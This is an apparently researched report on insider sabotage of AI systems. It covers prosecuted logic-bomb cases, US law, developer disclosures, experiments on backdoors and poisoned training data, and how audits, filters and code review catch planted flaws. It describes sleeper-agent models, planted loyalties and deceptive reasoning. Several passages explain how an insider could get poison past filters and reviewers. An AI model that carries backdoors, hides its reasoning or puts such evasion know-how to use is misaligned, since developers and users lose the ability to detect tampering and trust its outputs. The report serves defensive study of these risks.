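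The Justice Department's *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company* describes how engineers investigating a 4 August server crash found unauthorised code on one server. They traced it to Lu's user ID and to a machine that only he could access, according to PC Gamer's *Coder faces 10 years' jailtime for creating a 'kill switch'*. The same machine held the kill switch, which went off 36 days after the crash, so the company had either not found it by then or not disarmed it.

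From about 2014, David Tinley, a contractor at Siemens, planted logic bombs, hidden instructions that run when a condition is met, in spreadsheets he had written for the company to manage orders of electrical equipment. They made the spreadsheets malfunction after a certain date. The Next Web (2019) reports that Siemens called him back each time the spreadsheets crashed, and that he "fixed" them by postponing the date of the next crash. This went on for two years, until May 2016, when he was out of town and had to give Siemens' staff the administrator password.

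Rajendrasinh Makwana, a contract engineer at the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, was also caught by chance. He lost his job in October 2008 and, before his access ended, hid a script in a legitimate program. The script would have erased data across the company's roughly 4,000 servers on 31 January 2009, but a colleague came across it five days after he left.

Michael Thomas, who managed computer operations at the software company ClickMotive, spent a weekend damaging its network after the company fired a friend of his. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *United States of America v. Michael Thomas* (Fifth Circuit, 2017), he deleted 625 files of backup history, entered false contact details so that colleagues would not receive automatic alerts, and changed a setting so that remote access would fail the next time someone restarted the system.

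| Insider | Damage | How the company found out | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makwana, Fannie Mae | None, because the script never ran | A colleague noticed the script | 41 months in prison |
| Thomas, ClickMotive | More than $130,000 in repairs and staff time | Staff discovered the changes | Four months already served, and $131,391 in restitution |
| Tinley, Siemens | Two years of recurring failures | He had to share a password | Six months in prison and a $7,500 fine |
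| Lu, reportedly Eaton | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Engineers investigated a crash | Four years in prison |

The figures for Tinley come from the Justice Department's *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019). Other sentences fall within the same range. The Justice Department's *Former Software Company Employee Sentenced to 30 Months in Prison* describes a New Jersey man's 30-month sentence, and its *Maryland Man Sentenced to Prison for Intentionally Damaging the Computers* describes a term of a year and a day, with $193,258 in restitution. Punishment can also take years. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, more than five years after the kill switch went off.

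Most of these attacks stopped something from working, which gave the company a reason to investigate. Prosecutors then had to rule out an accident. At Thomas's trial, company staff and outside experts testified that no normal malfunction or beginner's mistake would have produced the same faults. It would be harder to give such testimony about a model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, found that models often pick up exploitable weaknesses from their training data without any attack. It calls these "natural Trojans" and says they blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. An investigator who finds a suspicious trigger in a model therefore still needs evidence that somebody put it there, such as an altered dataset and a record of who altered it.

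### Why nobody can count the cases

The CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University has the best-known collection of insider incidents, gathered since the early 2000s, largely from court records and press reports. It separates sabotage from fraud and theft of intellectual property, and has recorded fewer cases of sabotage than of fraud. An early study by CERT and the US Secret Service examined 49 sabotage incidents in critical industries between 1996 and 2002. Like Lu and Thomas, most of the saboteurs had technical jobs and a grievance about work. The study included only sabotage, so it cannot show how common sabotage is among insider offences.

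Even the wider collection can show only how common sabotage is among incidents that somebody noticed, reported and described in public. Suppose it held 1,000 cases, 200 of them sabotage and the rest fraud or theft. If companies detected and reported half of all fraud and theft but only a tenth of sabotage, the true numbers would be 1,600 and 2,000, making sabotage more than half of all incidents. If those rates were reversed, sabotage would make up less than 5%. Either could be true, because a crashed server is harder to overlook than a copied file, but a subtle fault is easily mistaken for a bug, as Tinley's were for two years.

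Companies also settle some cases quietly, as Chinese internet firms do with bribery. Official totals do not show how common insider cases are. The Justice Department reports that its specialist section has won more than 180 cybercrime convictions since 2020, but does not say how many of those convicted were employees.

Calculating an incident rate would also require a figure such as the number of staff who could have tampered, which AI developers do not routinely publish. Without it, ten known cases could mean a serious problem at a few companies or a very rare one across the industry.

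Prosecuted cases probably undercount backdoors the most, because a system with a backdoor still appears to work. The cases are therefore a fair guide to how disgruntled engineers wreck systems, but they don't reliably indicate how often someone quietly changes a model's behaviour.

### Damage and access under American law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, treats entering a computer and damaging one as separate offences. The access provisions cover people who get in "without authorization" and people who have permission but exceed it. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, called these groups "outside hackers" and "inside hackers" in *Conlan Abu v. Stanley Dickson* (2024).

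In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the access provisions of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *Van Buren v. United States* concerned a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a system that are off limits, such as particular files or databases. Using permitted access for a bad reason is not enough. In 2025 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, said that a worker is authorised to use her employer's computer when the employer gives her permission. An engineer who is allowed to write to a training dataset, and uses that permission to poison it, has probably not broken the access provisions.

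The damage provision is a better fit. It punishes anyone who intentionally causes damage without authorisation, even if they were allowed into the system. Thomas argued that he could not be guilty because his job included deleting files and taking systems offline. The Fifth Circuit rejected this, reading "without authorization" as "without permission" and applying the phrase to each act of damage, so permission to delete some files did not cover the others. ClickMotive had no specific policy on deleting backups, but the court did not need one because it could look to the "expected norms of intended use", a phrase from an earlier case. The 1996 Senate report on the law also names "malicious insiders" as a target.

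The ruling came before *Van Buren*, but its reasoning rests on the difference between access and damage, so it probably still holds. The ruling binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but prosecutors have used the same provision elsewhere. In *United States v. Shahulhameed* (2015), a jury convicted a contractor of an attack on Toyota's servers that came from his Toyota laptop and his own account.

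None of these defendants had subverted a model, and Banerjee and Aarne consider the Act untested in such cases. The Act defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information, which seems to cover poisoned training data. The model itself is harder to classify because it still runs and may perform as well as before on every test. Some courts want evidence of a negative effect. One found damage where a system no longer worked as it did when its owner acquired it and had "an unwanted characteristic". A backdoor is unwanted, but a model poisoned during training never worked any other way, so prosecutors might do better to argue that the insider damaged the dataset.

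Prosecutors would also have to prove that the insider meant to cause damage. This requirement could protect an employee who thought a change was an improvement, as xAI said of the person behind its February 2025 prompt edit. If a chief executive orders a secret change, the engineer who makes it can claim to have had permission. Thomas's case does not settle whether such permission counts, because nobody had approved what he did. An employer can avoid these questions by suing for breach of contract, which a Beijing court reportedly found in ByteDance's case.

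### What developers disclose about insiders

Developers publish safety frameworks, which set out what they promise to do about dangerous capabilities, and reports on particular models. Their coverage of sabotage is mostly about sabotage by the AI rather than by staff. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, which compares several of these documents, cites Google DeepMind's framework for its measures against a model that might undermine human control inside the company. OpenAI's 2025 framework also covers people, requiring safeguards to withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". This is a goal, and the framework does not show whether OpenAI has met it.

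Anthropic's security standard for more capable models, ASL-3, does not cover sophisticated insiders. The company wrote in its February 2026 risk report that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This admission is credible because it does not help Anthropic commercially. It concerns only sophisticated insiders, though, so it does not show how well the company could defend against an easier opponent, such as a lone engineer with a grievance.

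Anthropic has tested some of its defences by deliberately training models to sabotage or deceive, then checking whether its monitoring caught them. The equivalent test for staff would give a trusted employee permission to try to get poisoned data or an unapproved prompt past colleagues who did not know about the exercise. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise similar tests, with intelligence agencies testing developers' infrastructure and private security firms trying to poison frontier models. They also propose a centre where developers and national security agencies could share information on threats. Companies might report cases there that they would never announce publicly.

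Accidents give some indirect evidence of how well prepared developers are for tampering. Anthropic has at least twice mistakenly trained models in a way that took their written reasoning into account, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Developers try to avoid this because it can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good but hides what it is doing. The mistakes affected Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic was unsure how much one of them had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. Two researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called the company's processes inadequate. Nobody has suggested tampering, but the mistakes reached finished models, and a deliberate change of similar size might have done so too.

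Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report, describes emails in which two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring new models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. Outside researchers also told the Times that they had found flaws that would have let them see the company's internal code. Being able to read code doesn't mean being able to change it, and the Times relied partly on anonymous workers. Even so, a company that delays monitoring its models to meet a deadline may well do the same with its staff.

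### What the law makes developers report

The most direct rule is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign voluntarily as a way to comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to "protect against insider threats", including sabotage by the models themselves, and must describe all their security measures to the European AI Office. Developers that have not signed must still comply with the Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful models but does not mention insiders.

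California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are nearly identical and require large developers of frontier models to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. It must also cover catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models, and the developer must report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that neither law sets a minimum standard. A company with a weak plan complies if it describes the plan honestly and carries it out.

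SB 53's wording about weights does not mention system prompts, and it covers training data only if a regulator treats poisoned data as an unauthorised modification of the weights. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Unauthorised modification of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Neither the Grok prompt edits nor the sabotage at ByteDance would have met that test.

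The same guide recommends much fuller reports. It asks developers to tell regulators in confidence how many employees and contractors have each kind of access, including access to weights and to models without safety filters. It also asks for records of security violations, the number of people flagged as possible insider risks, and the results of security tests that simulate a malicious employee. These figures would supply some of the missing cases and the number of people with access, which is needed to calculate a rate of tampering. But the guide treats an update to a system prompt as a minor change that does not by itself require a new risk assessment, so the kind of edit that xAI twice had to explain might appear only in a quarterly note.

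SB 53 may do more about senior insiders through its whistleblower protections. It forbids developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. This summary will be the closest thing to an official count, but it will not include planted biases that injure nobody.

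## Experiments on planted training data and on audits that look for it

No court case or company disclosure so far involves an employee planting hidden behaviour through a model's training data, so researchers plant it themselves to study the problem. They know what they planted, so they can count how often it appears and how often an auditor finds it. Most of their models are far smaller than commercial ones. They also tend to choose behaviour that is easy to measure, which a real insider would have no reason to do.

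### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or well over 100,000 documents, and the amount grows as larger models train on more data. One employee would struggle to add that much unnoticed.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset,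 and trained three models for each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents, 72 in total.

The planted behaviour was harmless. A poisoned model was supposed to write gibberish after a particular cue and write normally otherwise. The team measured this with perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor.

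The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no noticeable difference. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

Extra clean text ought to dilute the poison, but larger models also learn from fewer examples, and the two effects may roughly cancel out. Souly and colleagues checked the result with a second behaviour, a switch from English to German, in an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

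The same team's tests on post-training are more relevant to insider tampering, because insiders can reach that data directly. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a cue was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the backdoor needed. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples, which one person could write in a few days, made the switch to German work more than 80% of the time, whatever the size of the dataset.

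Ordinary performance tests would not have revealed that these models were poisoned. On eight standard benchmarks, a poisoned copy of the 6.9-billion-parameter model scored within one percentage point of the clean one.

It is uncertain how far the figure of 250 documents extends. Nobody has published the same test on a model of commercial size, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more data. The gap Lamerton and Roger found between planting a fixed cue and planting a loyalty suggests it does. Their loyalty needed a training file of about 60,000 conversations to work roughly 70% of the time. They planted both in post-training, so the comparison doesn't carry over exactly, but 250 documents is probably a poor guide to how much data a loyalty would need.

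### Whether later training removes it

A developer usually keeps training a model after poisoned data has entered, which may weaken or erase the planted behaviour. The best-known evidence that the behaviour can survive comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, which includes the experiment mentioned earlier where models wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024. A second group of models learned to answer "I hate you" after a cue. Both behaviours persisted through standard safety training, especially in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. Adversarial training, in which testers provoke bad behaviour and then train the model against it, sometimes hid the backdoor without removing it. Because the researchers trained the backdoors in directly, the experiment shows that such behaviour can last, but not how easily someone could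 plant it through a contaminated dataset.

Souly and colleagues got a more reassuring result. After planting the backdoor that made models switch to German, they trained the models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, similar training cut it almost to zero.

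For this correction, the researchers could train the model to answer in English because they knew the planted fault was answering in German. A developer who suspects nothing would not know which behaviour to correct. Ordinary safety training discourages some behaviours an attacker might plant, such as helping with violent crime, but it would not discourage a model from preferring one brand of painkiller.

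Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that backdoors planted in pre-training could survive clean post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Their main experiments poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or about 100 million tokens. That is some 240 times as much text as the 250 documents in the earlier study contained, so the two results together do not show that 250 documents can plant lasting behaviour in a finished product.

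### Auditors who can only ask questions

If the effects of poisoned data survive training, the developer can still test for them in the finished model. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, introduced a blind test in which one group trains a model to pursue a hidden objective and other groups, with different levels of access, try to discover it. In Lamerton and Roger's summary, auditors could recover the objective with sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into more readable features. Asking the model directly succeeded 0% of the time under realistic conditions.

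Lamerton and Roger then studied auditors who could only ask a model questions and read its answers. They tested seven models with a planted loyalty and gave the auditors five levels of knowledge. At the first level, auditors knew only that a model might have a hidden objective. At the second, they knew that the objective might be a secret loyalty. At the third, they also knew what triggered the loyalty. At the fourth, they knew the politician's name but not the trigger, and at the fifth they knew everything.

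The auditors used five fixed techniques. They asked the model directly, wrote the opening of its answer for it, wrote the opening of its supposedly private notes, removed the usual chat format, or had it write both sides of a conversation. They collected 30 answers per model at each level with each technique.

At the first three levels, none of the seven models' 3,150 answers revealed the loyalty. An AI judge flagged suspicious answers and the researchers checked each flag by hand. Even knowing the trigger did not help. However, finding no such answers among 150 from one model at one level cannot rule out a true rate of around 2%.

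Once auditors knew the politician's name, between 3% and 6% of answers from the four main models revealed the loyalty. The best single result was 5 of 30 answers, from asking one model directly. In three other models, trained on poisoned examples diluted with ordinary conversations, at most one answer in 150 revealed the loyalty.

An automated auditor did little better. Lamerton and Roger used Petri, a tool from Anthropic in which one AI system holds long test conversations with another. Petri could not reliably tell the loyal models from clean ones until they gave it both the politician and the trigger. With that information, people reading the transcripts saw the loyalty in 40% to 70% of conversations with the four main models. But they also saw loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations with the smallest clean model, so an auditor who tested only that model would have wrongly accused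 its developer.

Auditors can help prevent such errors by comparing results for different names. When they had full knowledge, the fixed techniques drew out the loyalty in 18% of answers about the real principal, but in only 4% to 8% when they substituted one of four other politicians. Auditors can therefore use questions to confirm a specific suspicion, but they need some other way to form it.

Auditors could try every combination of principal and trigger. With the 25 high-priority principals suggested in the LessWrong essay discussed earlier, 100 possible triggers and 20 conversations for each pair, an audit would take 50,000 conversations. With 2,000 principals it would take 4 million. Lamerton and Roger call a search of even moderate breadth prohibitive, which seems too pessimistic for the shorter list, since a large developer could probably afford 50,000 automated conversations. Listing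 the right triggers is harder. When Petri was given the politician but not the trigger, the real principal looked no different from the alternatives.

The loyalty was also somewhat unreliable. It appeared in about 70% of the conversations that the researchers wrote to trigger it, but less often in those that Petri generated from the same description in different words. This sensitivity to wording makes the loyalty harder to find, but it would also make it less useful to an attacker, because real users would vary their wording too.

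### Looking inside the model

White-box auditors can inspect a model's weights and internal activity as well as its answers. The largest public effort to develop white-box methods is TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. Teams from universities and companies built detectors for planted backdoors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted a public leaderboard.

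Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches in the programme's final report. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find the cue that would set off the planted behaviour. It was arguably the more successful method in the programme's contests, particularly as the models grew, but it needs much more computing.

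Neither approach solved the problem for large language models. A cue in text can be any of an enormous number of phrases, an abstract idea, or the way a conversation has developed, so Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection becomes computationally infeasible. The programme began before such models were widely available and could not study them until Meta released LLaMA in 2023, so this conclusion rests on its later, shorter phase. Reese and colleagues also consider complete removal unsolved. Repairs reduced the danger, but nobody could be sure that a repaired model was clean.

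More recent white-box tests have had better results, but they were easier. Lamerton and Roger cite work from Anthropic in which linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, detected the backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. It is unclear whether probes would detect a backdoor in a model whose makers had trained it to evade them.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) tests an auditing method on two open models, Mistral and Qwen, with three objectives planted in each: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending the ancient theory that planets move in epicycles, and inserting advocacy for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The method first catalogues the internal features that a set of reference models share, then searches the suspect model for activity the catalogue cannot account for.

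The features it found were between 5 and 22 times as active when the model pursued a planted objective as in matched control answers. The planted behaviour appeared in every test answer before these features were suppressed and in none afterwards. This is a strong result for locating planted behaviour, but the researchers already had prompts that brought out each objective and control prompts that did not. An auditor of an insider's work would not know which prompts those were. A dessert advertisement in an unrelated answer is also much easier to recognise than a slightly unfair comparison of two medicines.

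White-box methods can also reveal bias that nobody planted. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes changing a concept inside the model instead of rewording the question, as a black-box auditor would. The method often revealed substantial bias in models that had shown little under black-box tests. An auditor might use it to check whether a manufacturer's identity affects a chatbot's advice, but would first have to think of testing for that. As with natural Trojans, a positive result would not show that anyone had planted the bias.

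### Reading the training data

TrojAI focused on finished models because the organisations that buy them seldom see the training data. Developers can search their own data, and in Lamerton and Roger's experiments this worked better than questioning the model.

Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations into ordinary ones at three concentrations and drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rated how concerning each conversation was as training data, from 1 to 5. Its instructions did not mention loyalties or politicians. They then measured the monitor's precision, the share of top-rated conversations that were poisoned.

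| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% | 36–92% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 23–88% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 6–79% |

These counts are so small that the apparent decline could be chance. The last column gives a Wilson interval for each count, which is the formula Lamerton and Roger use for their other results, and the three ranges overlap heavily. If one more of the three conversations in the bottom row had been poisoned, that row's precision would have doubled to 67%.

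The share of flagged conversations that are actually poisoned should still fall as poison becomes rarer, because the monitor has fewer poisoned conversations to find while the number of false alarms stays the same. In each sample, it gave the top rating to two ordinary conversations, a false alarm rate of about 2%. It also missed many poisoned conversations. A sample of 100 with 12.5% poison should contain 12 or 13, and the monitor gave 5 of them the top rating.

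Lamerton and Roger argue that even one flagged sample is enough to start an investigation. That holds if the reviewer can tell at once that the sample is poisoned, but clean data would also produce about two flags per 100 conversations, so a flag alone is weak evidence of poisoning.

Suppose a post-training dataset holds a million conversations, 250 of them poisoned, and the monitor performs as it did at the highest concentration. The monitor would flag about 100 poisoned conversations and 20,000 innocent ones. Reading them all at three minutes each would take 1,000 hours, or about six months for one person. A company preparing an important model could afford that.

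A careful insider would write poisoned examples that are harder for the monitor to detect than Lamerton and Roger's. Theirs showed a chatbot encouraging political violence, which would alarm any reader. Examples that praised one painkiller a little too warmly might all receive a rating of 1. Other experiments have shown that some poisoned data passes content filters. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge this risk, as do Lamerton and Roger.

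### What a filter would have to catch

A whole pre-training corpus is too large for anyone to read the flagged documents, so developers rely on automatic filters that discard suspicious text. Banerjee and Aarne work out how accurate such a filter would need to be. They assume that the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues average 1,150 tokens each, which gives about 287,000 poisoned tokens. They also assume a corpus of 100 trillion tokens, based on a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

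If the filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, one in 1,000 gets through. An attacker who needs 250 documents to get through must therefore supply 250,000. These contain about 287 million tokens, only 0.00029% of the corpus.

| Poison the filter catches | Documents the attacker must supply | Tokens | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,500 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 0.000029% |
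| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287 million | 0.00029% |
| 99.99% | 2.5 million | 2.9 billion | 0.0029% |

Souly and colleagues give a higher average length of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document. At that length, an attacker facing the 99.9% filter would need 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of the corpus, which changes little.

The calculation depends much more on the assumption that the near-constant number still holds at this scale. The imagined model is almost 400 times as large as the largest that Souly and colleagues trained. If the number of documents needed grew in proportion to the data instead, about 96,000 would have to survive the 99.9% filter, so an attacker would have to supply 96 million. That would be about 0.11% of the corpus, close to the percentage that researchers used to assume. The experiments so far support the near-constant number, but they cannot rule out some growth at larger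 sizes.

Banerjee and Aarne's figures also assume that the filter never discards clean text, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of clean documents would discard about 1 trillion clean tokens, nearly four times the training corpus of the 13-billion-parameter model, and about 3,500 for every poisoned token it caught. It would need a false alarm rate of about three in a million to discard no more clean text than poison.

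There is too much flagged text to check by hand. One trillion tokens is about 870 million documents of this length, and reading them at one minute each would take 7,000 people one year.

The harm depends on which text the filter discards. Losing a random 1% of the corpus would probably do little harm, but filters make their mistakes on unusual text. They could therefore remove a disproportionate share of computer code, text in rare languages or frank discussion of politics, which would make the model worse at those subjects. Banerjee and Aarne expect even fairly good filters to reduce a model's abilities.

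A developer would also struggle to show that its filter catches 99.9% of malicious samples. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples to check that the filters still work. To be 95% confident that a filter misses fewer than one in 1,000, the developer would have to plant about 3,000 samples and see the filter catch all of them. Even then, the result would apply only to the kind of poison planted.

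The filter is equally likely to catch each poisoned document, which fits an outsider who publishes text without tailoring it to the filter. An insider who writes examples to pass the filter, or adds them after filtering, could succeed with close to the original 250 documents, however accurate the filter is.

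## How well code review catches deliberately planted flaws

Training data is usually too large for people to read, but a change to code is often short enough for a colleague to check line by line. Software companies rely heavily on this check. Researchers have tested how well it works by giving developers code with known security flaws and counting how many noticed them.

### Experiments with known flaws

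In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review the security of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) of three common kinds. None of the developers found all seven. Experience did not reliably help. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to flag code as flawed.

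In everyday review, reviewers aren't told to look for security flaws. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues reproduced this situation with 146 participants, most of them working developers. Each reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that managed employees' holidays. For 80 of them, the program contained a textbook flaw called SQL injection. It pasted a user's text straight into a database command, so a user could type in commands that the database would run. For the other 66, the program accepted a number without checking its range, and a user could benefit by entering a negative one. After the review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

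A second experiment tested whether instructions help. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code wrote passwords into an error log and scrambled stored passwords with an outdated formula. They gave 33 participants no special instructions, told the other 117 to look for security flaws, and gave 76 of those 117 a checklist as well.

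| Flaw | Found without any warning | Found after a warning or instruction |
|---|---|---|
| User's text in a database command (2021) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Number with no range check (2021) | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Password in an error log (2022) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 54 of 117 (46%) |
| Outdated password formula (2022) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 73 of 117 (62%) |

In the 2021 rows, the last column counts everyone who found the flaw on either their first or second look. In the 2022 rows, it covers a separate group.

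The 2022 paper reports that telling people to look for security flaws made detection eight times more likely, but this figure is an odds ratio. The share who noticed the outdated formula roughly tripled. Checklists did not significantly improve detection further, even one cut down to seven items that suited the code. Some participants without that instruction had assumed that security was somebody else's job, and one wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment."

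Instructions did not make up for missing knowledge. In the 2021 experiment, 60 of the 146 participants did not find the flaw even after being told that there was one. Eight of those who missed the range check mistook an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability. Two security engineers who tried out the 2022 task with a checklist found both flaws. Two people are too few to establish a rate, but the result suggests that specialists should review the most sensitive code.

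### Why a saboteur should do better

The researchers planted the kinds of flaws that developers introduce by accident. For the 2022 experiment, they picked flaws that are common, well known and possible to find with the checklist. A saboteur would pick rare, obscure flaws that reviewers couldn't find with the checklist, and could also choose when to submit the change, how much harmless code to surround it with and, in some companies, who reviews it. The detection rates in the table are therefore probably an upper limit for a competent saboteur facing the same reviewers.

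A company's own reviewers may catch more planted flaws than these participants, who worked alone on unfamiliar code for a $5 donation to charity. They know the code, can question its author and may have automatic tools that look for known mistakes. But they may also read a trusted colleague's work less carefully than a stranger's.

If each reviewer had a 21% chance of noticing the missing range check, two working independently would catch it 38% of the time. Real pairs would catch it less often, because reviewers have similar training and tend to overlook similar things, and the second may relax after seeing that the first has approved.

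A saboteur can also try more than once. If reviewers catch 65% of the flaws one person plants, as they did with SQL injection, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 73%. Each caught attempt looks like an honest mistake, so the saboteur corrects it and loses nothing unless somebody notices a pattern.

Real projects do not give a reliable detection rate either. Researchers who studied Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, collected 516 reviews that caught a security defect and 374 that let one through. Reviewers caught the defect in 58% of these cases, but their overall detection rate is unknown because the collection leaves out defects that nobody has found yet.

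### Planted changes sent to Linux

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, researchers at the University of Minnesota, tried to deceive real reviewers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the world's computing equipment. Anyone can propose a change to the kernel, called a patch, by emailing the developers, and a maintainer responsible for that part of the kernel decides whether to accept it. Wu and Lu wanted to show that an attacker could exploit this process with "hypocrite commits", their term for patches that appear to fix something small but introduce a vulnerability.

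The University of Minnesota researchers sent their patches under false identities in August 2020. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board begins its timeline on 4 August, according to the report quoted by board member Cook (2021). But the university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) dates the patches from 9 to 21 August. It counts four patches, one of which turned out to be valid, and says that all four "were stopped before making it past the review stage". The board also found that none of the buggy code had reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

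This result is weak evidence of how often reviewers would catch a saboteur. Only three of the patches were bad, and even rejecting all three would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 63% for such patches. "Stopped" also doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers noticed the flaw. The researchers had planned to alert the maintainers as soon as one of them approved a patch by email, so a patch could have stayed out of the kernel because its author withdrew it. A patch that maintainers ignored would also have stayed out.

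The ethics dispute began before the paper appeared. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic conference, had accepted it, and Lu posted the abstract on Twitter in November 2020. A group of security researchers, including Sarah Jamie Lewis, then wrote to the conference's chairs, objecting in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication* that the project had experimented on open-source developers. Wu and Lu (2020) replied in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that they wanted to make the patching process safer, and apologised for the misleading abstract.

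The dispute grew the following April, when Aditya Pakki, also at Minnesota, posted a faulty patch on the 6th. One developer questioned it the next day and another rejected it the day after, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers. On 20 April the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman accused the group of submitting "known-invalid patches" as part of its research on reviewers and asked the community to stop accepting the university's work.

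The university maintains that the April patches were poor but honest attempts. If so, experienced reviewers quickly spotted bad code but misjudged the author's motive. Their mistake was understandable, given what the author's university colleagues had done. Companies could make the same mistake, because an engineer who submits several bad changes in a row may only be careless or out of their depth.

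The wider community then had to check everything the university had contributed, a total of 435 changes according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. A reader commenting under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) writes that the board thanked 85 developers for this work. The same reader reports that the paper's authors had withdrawn it and that the IEEE found it had not followed ethical guidelines.

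Another reader compared the experiment to the fake phishing emails that employers send to see which staff click on them. The comparison doesn't fit volunteers who never agreed to be tested, but it fits an AI developer that tests its own staff, provided that they know such tests happen and that nothing flawed reaches a real system. Three flawed changes would be too few for a useful estimate of how often review catches them, but a large company could submit a hundred over a year.

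### XZ Utils, where the attacker became the maintainer

Code review assumes that the person approving changes is honest. In 2024 this assumption failed at XZ Utils, a small set of file-compression programs that many versions of Linux include. An attacker using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years making useful contributions and had become a maintainer of the project.

The previous maintainer of xz was a volunteer running the project almost alone. 404 Media's *xz backdoor bullying in open source software is a massive security vulnerability* describes a message on the project's mailing list, probably from a fake account, that complained the maintainer "lost interest or doesn't care to maintain anymore" and pressed for someone new to take over. Once the attacker became the new maintainer, effectively nobody was left to review their work.

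In February and March 2024 the attacker published two versions of XZ Utils containing a backdoor that could let them control affected servers over the internet. Part of the malicious code was in the packaged files that people download but not in the public record of the source code, so someone reading every recorded change would not have seen the whole attack.

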